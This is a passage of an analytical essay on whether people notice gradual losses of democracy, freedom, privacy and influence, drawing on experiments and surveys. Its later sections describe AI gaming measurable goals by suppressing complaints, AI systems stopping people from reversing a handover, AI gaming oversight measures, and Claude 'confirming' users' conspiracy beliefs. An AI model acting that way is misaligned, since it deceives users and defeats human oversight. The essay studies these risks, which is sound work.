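In *Cracks in the System*, Orosz, Salamon and colleagues tried something similar with 1,175 Hungarians, though in a single session. One group read personal accounts and expert comments about how authoritarian systems build up gradually, through small legal changes, loyal appointments and subtle fear. Another read about cracks in these systems, such as members of the elite defecting or people starting to mock the propaganda. A control group read about healthy competition. Everyone then explained the main idea as if to a younger person.

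The researchers then showed participants statements in the style of an authoritarian leader, for example that independent courts must not stand in the way of the nation's interests. The researchers expected the lesson on gradual build-up to make people more critical of these statements than the lesson on cracks would, but it made them less critical.

| Average answer | Control | Gradual build-up | Cracks |
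|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the statements (1–6) | 2.82 | 2.72 | 2.53 |
| Perceived threat to democracy (1–6) | 3.97 | 4.12 | 4.32 |
| Moral outrage (1–6) | 3.36 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Negative feelings towards the government (1–7) | 3.80 | 4.17 | 4.35 |

The last row concerns a May 2025 bill to restrict independent media and civil groups with foreign funding. Of the four measures, the lesson on gradual build-up reliably raised only outrage and negative feelings towards the government, while the lesson on cracks affected all four. Its effects on agreement and perceived threat were also reliably larger than those of the other lesson, but the differences in outrage and feelings towards the government could be due to chance.

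Orosz and colleagues suggest that Hungarians, after more than a decade of gradual decline, had already heard a great deal about it. If Hungarians had simply failed to see how small changes add up, the lesson on gradual build-up should have helped them more. The result fits better with people who knew about the decline but doubted that anything could change. Signs of weakness in the government might reduce this resignation.

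Another possible explanation is that the lesson on cracks held people's attention better, because defections and public mockery make a livelier story than legal changes. The effects were modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations for the lesson on cracks, and the researchers measured them immediately afterwards. Neither lesson changed how much people agreed with the bill itself, which suggests that people can become angrier at a government without changing their opinion of what it proposes.

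The effects were mostly similar for government and opposition supporters. This suggests that people loyal to a party still respond to some warnings, at least when the warning does not name their party.

### Ratings by experts and by citizens

Experiments cannot show whether citizens notice a decline that takes 16 years. Comparing citizens' ratings of their democracy with experts' ratings over the same years might show this, but neither set of ratings is neutral.

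The V-Dem Institute asks experts to assess countries' democracies. Its 2026 report found that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Democratic backsliding*. But *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* examined indicators that do not depend on judgement, such as how well governing parties do in elections, and found little sign of global decline over a decade. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these indicators miss. The experts may also have become stricter or more pessimistic, much as people in Levari's experiments called more dots blue when blue dots became rare. If so, citizens who saw no decline may sometimes have been right.

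Citizens' ratings of their democracy depend heavily on whether they support the party in power. Hern cites research by Matthew Singer in which Latin Americans rated their democracy more highly when they shared the president's party, whatever the democracy's actual quality. A country's average rating can therefore change just because the government gains or loses supporters. Suppose supporters rate their democracy at 7 out of 10 and everyone else rates it at 4. If the government's support falls from 50% to 30%, the average drops from 5.5 to 4.9, although the institutions have not changed. High support for a government could likewise keep the average up while democracy declines.

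Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking only at people who support the governing party throughout. If these people also give lower ratings over time, loyalty is unlikely to be the reason. The fall in Polish ratings of judicial independence after 2017 would be more informative if we knew how much of it came from Law and Justice's own voters.

Poland also shows how far an election result can lag behind public concern. Yeung notes that voters re-elected President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, in 2020, then turned out in record numbers at the next parliamentary election and removed the party from government. Some voters may have needed those years to make up their minds, while others had objected from the start but were in the minority.

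### Hungary's election in 2026

Hungarians took longer, and Orbán had been in power for 16 years when Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated him on 12 April 2026 (Visegrad Insight, *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory*, 2026). According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by democracy campaigners, Tisza won 55.3% of the vote, while Orbán's party, Fidesz, fell from about 54% in 2022 to 36.7%, and turnout reached 79%.

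Like most people in Yeung's experiment, a majority of Hungarian voters eventually turned against the leader. But Fidesz still won easily in 2022, when Hungary's courts had already been losing independence for many years. If voters were reacting mainly to the state of the courts, the timing would need explaining, since so many of them reacted only in the last four years.

The campaign offers a simpler explanation. *Breaking the Spell* describes how Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages and concentrated on bread-and-butter issues. He had once supported Fidesz, which may have made it easier for other disappointed supporters to follow him. The vote share does not show how many of these supporters had minded the state of the courts all along.

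The result shows that voters can still remove a government after a long decline in democracy. The political scientist Javier Corrales argues more generally in ECPS's *Prof. Corrales* that even heavily manipulated elections can remain competitive.

Hungarians now have to judge a different government, one that is making changes quickly. With 55% of the vote, Tisza won 141 of 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. In its first hundred days it began to reshape the presidency, the Constitutional Court and the rest of the judiciary, and this sometimes caused controversy. Even voters who followed the earlier decline closely and welcome these changes have to check whether the new government is restoring the limits on its power or replacing Orbán's judges with its own.

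## Lost freedom, lost control and lost privacy

The lesson on cracks in authoritarian systems may have affected Hungarians more because it gave them hope that resistance could succeed. People who think they can still keep a threatened freedom often fight harder for it, while people who see no chance may stop trying or decide that they never wanted it much.

### Fighting for a threatened freedom

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm published a theory of reactance, the motive to win back a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. In one of his early experiments, described in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

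In Brehm's theory, reactance is strongest when people expected to have a freedom, care about it and face a serious threat to it. Someone who has parked free outside her house for years should therefore resent a parking charge more than a new neighbour who expected to pay. A small loss can also provoke strong reactance if people take it as a sign that they will lose other freedoms.

Reactance doesn't always pass quickly. *New Directions in Reactance Research* describes a study in which people followed a healthy-eating goal for a week. Their reactance was just as strong a week later, and it affected their attitudes and behaviour for up to four months. A government that introduces small restrictions a few weeks apart therefore can't count on people calming down in between.

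### Giving up

In an experiment that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967, some dogs could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel, while others got the same shocks but could not stop them. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier, but most of those that had lacked control failed to escape. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness.

Their theory, which they set out in *Learned Helplessness*, depends on comparing two probabilities. A person has no control over an outcome if it is equally likely whether or not she acts, so one can measure her control as

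chance of the outcome if she acts − chance of the outcome if she does not.

If a new rule gets changed 40% of the time when an employee objects and 10% of the time when she doesn't, objecting raises the chance of a change by 30 percentage points. If both figures are 10%, she has no control, even though some rules do change.

People can lose this kind of control without any clear sign. Suppose 50% of objections used to succeed and now 40% do. An observer would need records of nearly 400 objections from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employee who objects twice a year could not detect it from her own experience. If she has stopped objecting, she also has no way to discover that objections have started to work again.

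Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, gave students either loud tones they couldn't stop or problems that had no solution. Both made the students worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams afterwards. Helplessness had spread from one kind of task to another, so someone who has failed to get a company to delete her data might also expect little from complaining about a court.

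Maier and Seligman reversed part of their theory in 2016. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) explain in *From helplessness to controllability* that passivity now seems to arise without being learned, because long exposure to something unpleasant strongly activates cells in the brainstem. An animal that learns it can control the event activates circuits in the front of the brain that dampen this response.

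This changes who we should expect to be passive. The original theory was that people become passive because their efforts have failed, but under the revised one, someone who joins a company after its employees have lost their say could be passive without ever having tried to change anything. Her older colleagues might resist for longer, since dogs that first learned to stop the shocks did not become helpless later. But much of the evidence comes from animals receiving shocks, and losing some privacy seldom causes that kind of distress.

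Camille Wortman and Brehm combined reactance and helplessness in a single model in 1975. In their model, people who expect to control an outcome try harder when they first fail. If they keep failing, they stop expecting control and give up. The more the outcome matters, the stronger both reactions should be.

*Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems* reports an experiment with students that fits this model well. After one unsolvable problem, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who blamed outside causes, and they did better on the next task. After four such problems, they felt more incompetent and did worse. But Thoits describes the experimental findings on uncontrollable stress as inconsistent. The model is also hard to refute unless researchers measure expectations separately, because they could otherwise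 say that anyone who keeps trying still expects control.

### Restrictions that are certain

Brehm's theory seems to conflict with Elster's account of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Laurin and colleagues suggested that people resist a restriction while they might still avoid it, but justify it once it is certain.

They first asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with students who read nothing about a government decision, the first group viewed lower limits more favourably and the second less favourably. Only frequent drivers showed these effects.

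In the second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban that would affect them, and half about one in India. In the first group, people who read that the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still vote it down, even if this was unlikely, said it mattered more. In the India group, answers did not reliably depend on how certain the ban was. This suggests that people in the first group changed their minds because the ban would affect them, rather than because its certainty made it seem like a good idea.

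These studies had only about 25 to 32 people per condition, and the restrictions were imaginary. In the first study, the evidence that students as a whole resisted the uncertain law was also weak (p = 0.06). Laurin later found a similar effect with a real restriction. People in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before, although they'd had little time to get used to it.

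People may not justify an extreme restriction even when it is certain. Laurin and colleagues doubt, for example, that Americans would justify a law under which the state arranged all marriages. People's reactions also depend on whether they think about the restriction. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and colleagues found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

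### How slowness affects resistance

Gradual loss of freedom should weaken reactance, because each threat is small and people may come to expect less of it each year. People are also less likely to notice a restriction that comes in small steps.

The effect of certainty is harder to predict. In a slow loss, people have reason to justify the completed steps but could still prevent the next one, whereas a sudden and complete loss leaves them nothing to prevent. Laurin's results therefore imply that a slow loss could meet more resistance than a sudden one if people see the next step coming. A government could avoid this resistance by announcing each step only after completing it.

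Repeated failure should favour the government, even if citizens notice every step. Suppose a citizen gives her first protest an even chance of success, then lowers her estimate to 1 in 3 after one failure, 1 in 4 after two, and so on. Each protest takes effort that she values at 1.5 points of freedom. If each step takes 10 points, which a successful protest would save, she should give up after the fifth failure, when her estimate is 1 in 7 and the expected gain is only 1.4 points. By then she has lost 50 points. If each step takes 5 points, the expected gain falls below 1.5 points after only two failures, when she has lost 10 points.

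She has reasoned correctly about each protest but ignored the chance that one success would deter later steps. Someone who sees the protest as defending all her remaining freedom should keep protesting for much longer.

Websites face a similar choice when they introduce advertisements or fees. *Boiling the frog optimally* analyses this with a survivor curve, which gives the share of users who will tolerate an inconvenience of a given size. Suppose 95% of users would stay if a website added one minute of advertising, and 80% would stay if it added two minutes at once. If those who stay after the first minute adapt fully, so that 95% of them also accept a second, adding one minute at a time keeps about 90% of the original users instead of 80%.

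But if 80% would tolerate one minute and 70% would tolerate two, adding one minute at a time keeps only 80% of 80%, or 64%, while adding both at once keeps 70%, so the website should add both at once. Even when people adapt completely, small steps may not meet less resistance, depending on how many people object to any change at all.

### Wanting control over personal data

Companies have collected more and more personal data over roughly thirty years of the commercial internet. This makes privacy a useful real-world example of gradual loss, although no similar country lost the same privacy overnight and could serve as a comparison.

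*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Of these, 84% agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept having little. The paper classes the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

By 2022, the resigned share had risen to 74%, according to a survey reported in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. Most people answered online instead of by telephone, which may account for some of the rise. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the same survey, 80% of 2,014 people said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them, and the same share thought that what companies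 learned could harm them.

These results are evidence against the idea that people simply got used to losing privacy. People counted as resigned only if they still wanted control, and the resigned share grew. Resignation also did not differ significantly by age in 2015. If younger people had judged privacy by the lower standard they grew up with, fewer of them should have wanted control.

People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned, so ignorance doesn't explain resignation. But many people didn't know how much privacy they had lost. In 2022, 82% didn't know that America's main health privacy law allows exercise and fertility apps to sell data about their users to marketers.

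"Resigned" may be too strong a word for what the survey measured. 58% of people agreed with both statements, but about 55% would have done so even if their answers to the two were unrelated. Someone can also want control, correctly believe that she has little, and still try to get more.

Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick (2016) held focus groups with young American adults. The participants understood the risks of sharing information online, cared about them and took some precautions. But they felt they lost control of information once they had shared it, because companies were secretive and friends could pass it on.

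### Did people make a fair trade?

Marketers argue that people willingly exchange data for discounts and services. Turow and colleagues tested this in 2015 with three statements about such exchanges. Only 4% of people agreed with all three, and 21% agreed on average. However, the statement people rejected most often described companies collecting data "without my knowing". Some of the 91% who rejected it may have objected to the secrecy rather than the exchange.

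The survey also asked whether people would let their supermarket record their purchases in return for discounts, and 43% said yes. When they heard that the supermarket would use the records to guess their racial or ethnic background, only 19% still agreed. Many people had apparently accepted the deal without thinking about what their shopping could reveal.

In the survey by Turow and colleagues, resigned people accepted the deal for their data at about the same rate as others. Of those who accepted, 57% were resigned, compared with 58% of all respondents. These figures give little support to their suggestion that people give up data because they are resigned.

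| Group | Share of everyone surveyed | Accepted the supermarket deal |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 58% | 42% |
| Not resigned | 42% | 44% |
| Thought such exchanges fair | 21% | 66% |
| Did not think them fair | 79% | 37% |

Turow and colleagues acknowledge that resigned people were no more likely than others to accept the supermarket's offer. Believing in a fair exchange made people more likely to accept, but too few believed in it to account for most acceptances. A supermarket offer may be a poor test of resignation, though, because anyone can refuse it. Resignation should matter more when refusing means giving up a service that friends or employers expect people to use.

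The think tank ITIF (2016) describes a "privacy panic cycle", in which the public fears a new technology and then widely accepts it. If people accept it because they have learned that it is harmless, they have corrected a mistake rather than failed to notice a decline in privacy. This could be true of a particular device, such as a smart thermostat, even while people still worry about data collection in general.

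### How people act when they have a choice

If people care about privacy but see no way to protect it, they should act when protection becomes easy. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and industry figures suggested that most people refused. But refusing took only one tap, so even people who cared little about privacy could do it.

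Facebook users also protected themselves where they could. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, followed more than 5,000 of them, most of them undergraduates at the start. According to NDTV's *Web privacy and how consumers let down their guard*, they revealed more about themselves over time but became less willing to let everyone see it. They could hide their date of birth from strangers, but not from Facebook once they had entered it.

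People will also pay for privacy, but how much depends on whether they already have it. In one experiment in *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010), shoppers received either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link purchases to their names, and could then swap one for the other. About half of those given the anonymous card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy, but only about a tenth of those given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

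Some shoppers may have kept whatever card they had. Even so, the result suggests that people can value privacy less after losing it, which helps explain how a loss they would have refused in advance can persist. Surveys that rely on hypothetical choices may understate this effect. *Beyond the Privacy Paradox* (Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti, 2018) found that objective risk affected actual choices less than hypothetical ones, while risk relative to a reference point affected actual choices more.

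Companies can also influence whether people try to protect themselves. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that routine company practices encourage it. Even the name "privacy policy" is misleading. In the 2015 survey, 65% of people did not know that a website with such a policy may still share their information without permission. Turow and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 25 days a year.

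Draper and Turow propose that these practices cause resignation, but they do not test the theory. Researchers could test it by giving some users a simple way to refuse data collection and others a confusing one, then seeing which group was more willing to try the privacy settings of an unrelated service. Companies may also benefit when people feel in control rather than resigned. In experiments by Laura Brandimarte, Acquisti and George Loewenstein, people disclosed more when they had more control over whether their answers would appear publicly.

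American law generally lets companies use people's data if a privacy policy discloses the practice and people don't opt out. It therefore treats people who see no point in opting out the same as people who are happy with the exchange.

### Intrusive questions in rising order

In *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011) found that people were more likely to reveal sensitive information when a questionnaire began with its most intrusive questions than when it began with harmless ones and slowly became more intrusive. This is the opposite of what the boiling frog story suggests.

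The order of the questions changed how intrusive people thought they were, as Helson's theory predicts. If people's standard lags behind the questions, every question in a rising series seems more intrusive than normal, while in a falling series every question after the first seems mild. For the frog story to hold, their standard would have to keep up with the questions almost completely.

A later experiment contradicts this result. In *Disclosure decisions* (March 2026), Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues asked 1,276 people in Britain 18 questions about topics such as shopping, illness, drug use and sex. They varied the order of the questions, what people heard about others' answers, and whether a statement before each question explained why the company wanted to know.

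| What the researchers varied | Version | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Mildest first | 93.9% |
| | Random | 91.4% |
| | Most intrusive first | 89.8% |
| Others' behaviour | Over 90% had answered | 94.0% |
| | No information | 91.8% |
| | Under 45% had answered | 89.4% |
| Statement before each question | Relevant reason | 93.3% |
| | None | 92.0% |
| | Irrelevant fact | 90.9% |

Starting with mild questions worked best, as the frog story predicts, but the gap between the two extremes was less than one question out of 18. The researchers excluded 139 people who did not finish or took too long. If an intrusive first question made some people quit, the results would understate how much it put people off.

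The two experiments leave it unclear which order makes people reveal more. Neither closely resembles the growth of online tracking, because people filling in a questionnaire can see what they are being asked and can refuse to answer each question. Yeung's experiment with a misbehaving governor doesn't settle the matter either, since starting with the worst act made opposition appear earlier but didn't increase it in the end.

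What people heard about others made slightly more difference than the order did. This could matter for slow loss, because each person who gives up data makes doing so look more normal to the next. A whole population's sense of what is normal could then shift, even if the questions each person was asked never became more intrusive.

### Growing use of AI and growing opposition

Concern about AI rose in the United States as its use grew, though it should have fallen if using a technology made people comfortable with it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI will do more to hurt society than help it grew from 44% to 52% in a year, while the share who think it will do more to help fell from 22% to 14%. Frequent users may still have become more comfortable with AI while others became more worried. A study that followed the same people over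 time would show whether this happened.

Many Americans also still want AI to be controlled. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. People may feel powerless to protect themselves on their own and still think a law would help.

Opposition has grown especially fast where people can still prevent something. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and another 1,320 in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the second survey, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in the first, while wider opinions of AI stayed stable (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). By then protests had spread to dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres.

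This is what we would expect from Laurin's results, since people may still be able to prevent a proposed data centre. But residents may also have learned more about the effects on their electricity bills and water supply. Researchers could compare opinion in towns where a data centre is only proposed, towns where construction is certain but has not begun, and towns where one has operated for years. If people justify what they can't prevent, opposition should fall as soon as construction becomes certain. If they have to get used to the data centre first, opposition should fall only after they have lived with it for a while.

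## People who hand decisions to AI

Some writers on AI expect people to lose influence as companies, governments and individuals let AI do things that people used to do. Because this loss would consist of many separate decisions, it would be harder to notice than a proposed data centre, which residents can object to before anyone builds it.

### Losing influence by steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably satisfied. A dictator, for example, needs police officers,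 who might refuse an order.

If AI did most of this work, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Elections might continue, but a government that taxed AI companies instead of workers and used AI for policing would have less to fear from unhappy voters. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

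In an earlier account, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI trained by trial and error is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. A police force that relied on such systems might at first reduce both reported and actual crime. Later, the easiest way to improve its figures might be to suppress complaints and give citizens a false sense of security. Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while, until the systems become too complex for them to understand.

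### What would happen if everyone noticed

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the change and stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". Their reason is that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others, which would make the change hard to stop even if everyone saw it. Christiano expects much of the public to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, while experts disagree about whether it has, partly because people really are getting richer.

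The steps in the two accounts therefore depend on inattention to different degrees.

| Step | Would it work if everyone noticed? |
|---|---|
| Companies replace people with AI because their competitors do | Yes, unless a government restrains all the competitors |
| Countries that restrict AI fall behind those that don't | Yes, unless countries agree on limits |
| States need their citizens less and have less reason to listen to them | Yes |
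| Companies use their profits to influence laws and opinion | Partly: lobbying can work in the open, but propaganda works best on people who don't recognise it |
| Rising incomes hide people's loss of influence | No |
| AI improves official figures while the real problem gets worse | Not at first, because people who notice can correct the measure |
| Society becomes too dependent on AI to remove it | Yes |

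In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) gives the example of a police chief who may realise that a crime-prediction algorithm is unfair, but giving it up could make her department's crime figures worse and damage her career. Clarke also discusses the Māori, who lost much of their control over New Zealand after the British arrived. Each Māori chief needed British guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first.

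On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that a handover could also become irreversible. Once AI systems did most of the world's work, people would have no alternative to them, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the handover.

Laws can restrain competition, however. Many countries ban child labour, although some employers would profit from it. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI too, but warn that the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and that limits work poorly if only some countries adopt them. People are also unlikely to agree on limits to a change they haven't noticed, so noticing matters even for the steps that can happen when people are paying attention.

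### Conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal kind of loss in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that she believes false things, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to live by her values.

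Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how likely each conversation was to disempower the user. It found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had "confirmed" that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

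Figures this low are sensitive to small errors. If the rating model wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. But the scale had only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

In some conversations the harm seemed to have happened already. In 0.048%, users had adopted a false belief, and most still held it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, often by sending a message that Claude had written. Many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify such actions, so they would have missed many users who sent a message like this and never regretted it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people notice when they have acted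 against their values more readily than when they have come to believe something false.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average, and so did conversations in which users had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on these ratings would get little warning of the problem. Risky conversations also became more common over the year, though this could be because different people were leaving ratings. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone was handing over more decisions from month to month.

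### Trials lasting days or weeks

Randomised trials can follow the same people for longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B, an AI model Meta released in 2024, every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it friendlier for some people and colder for others.

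In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. Their pleasure faded, as in hedonic adaptation, but their attachment grew. As the month went on, they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions. Most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

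Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of people as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Some would be in this group by chance, because it depends on whether two noisy trends went up or down. Comparing the versions is more informative and suggests that one extra person joined the group for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so users had no clear loss of that kind to overlook.

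*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can change people's standards. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters with one that flattered them, challenged them or was neutral. At the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent just as much time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

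Here the standard seems to have risen, whereas the worry about slow decline is that standards fall. People became less satisfied with their friends, although there is no sign that their friends had changed. The effect was small, but people may seek out the kind of AI that causes it. When 500 other people tried all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

Two other trials are weaker evidence of what AI itself changes, because everyone in them used it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but people chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on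 five consecutive days. How close they felt to it, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

### Judging one's own skill

People often overestimate how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, but the tasks took 86. They judged their speed without AI well, since they expected 99 seconds and needed 94. People who had done their first two tasks with AI were more likely to use it for later ones, although it saved little or no time.

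Experience doesn't always correct such mistakes. In early 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on some tasks but not others. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on those tasks, but even after finishing they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Today's much stronger models may well save them time.

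People can misjudge the quality of their work too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people answered logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, using a language model raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

None of this shows whether people know what they can still do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Those who never asked for help improved substantially, while those who used AI did worse alone than their results with AI had suggested. A manager who judged the AI users' skill by those results would have overestimated it, and the users themselves might have done the same.

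The best-known study of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop. The researchers did not ask the doctors how well they thought they could work without AI.

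Even an attentive doctor could easily have missed a decline of this size. In 100 examinations before and 100 after, she would on average have found adenomas in 28 patients and then in 22, a difference that chance alone often produces. She would need about 800 examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the decline. The clinics could detect it because they had pooled many doctors' records.

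Researchers could test directly whether doctors notice a loss of skill by asking them, before they start using AI and again a year later, to predict how often they would find adenomas without it. If their actual detection rate without AI fell but their predictions didn't, they would have lost skill without knowing it.

### Mathematicians who noticed within months

People can notice quickly when AI changes their prospects. In March 2026, a doctoral student's essay, *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, advised others at the same stage "Do not worry too much", but warned that this might be outdated for later readers. By autumn, many early-career mathematicians were worried. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of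 staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people notice what they have lost to AI only when it is too late. But these mathematicians had a lot at stake, understood the field, and could follow AI's progress from one published proof to the next. An office worker who lets AI write a few more of her emails each month has no such events to follow. She can also readily explain the change as a way to save time, and Wilson and Gilbert's AREA model predicts that people stop thinking about changes they can explain.

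The survey measured what mathematicians believed about their chances, and they may be too pessimistic. Noticing the change also gave them little power over it. A student can learn to use AI or leave the field, but she can't slow AI down by herself. She may become resigned to it, as many internet users have become resigned to losing their privacy.

### Testing for a loss that nobody notices

One objection to theories of unnoticed loss is that they can't be tested. A believer can take protest against AI as a sign that people have seen the danger, and contentment as a sign that they have missed it. Because such a theory fits both outcomes, it can't be used to identify which people are losing influence.

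Researchers may be able to measure a loss that the people affected don't notice, as with the Polish clinics' records. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Researchers could compare such measures with people's own estimates of their influence. If people's influence fell but their estimates stayed the same, they would have missed the loss. If both fell, they would have noticed it. If their influence held steady, there would be no loss to explain.

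Finding a good measure is harder. Kulveit and colleagues admit there is often no outside standard for how well a society serves its people. AI's share of decisions is also a poor measure of lost influence, because a system that makes every purchase for its owner may be doing exactly what she wants.

A better measure would be what happens when people and AI disagree. Suppose city officials decide on building permits with advice from an AI system. In the first year their view prevails in 80% of disagreements, and five years later in only 30%, yet they still say that they make the decisions. They may have lost control without noticing, or they may have learned that the AI is usually right. Researchers could test which is true by adding a few deliberate errors to the advice, with a safeguard against harm. Officials who still had control would catch the errors and overrule the AI.

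Christiano's account suggests that any such measure could stop working once AI systems had a reason to improve the score. It would help to keep some of the tests secret and to have people who don't depend on the same systems run them. Someone could still claim that every measure will fail at once and nobody will be able to tell. No observation could count against that claim, so the objection succeeds against it.

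The comparison also needs measurements from before people began using AI, which the Polish clinics had but many professions may not.
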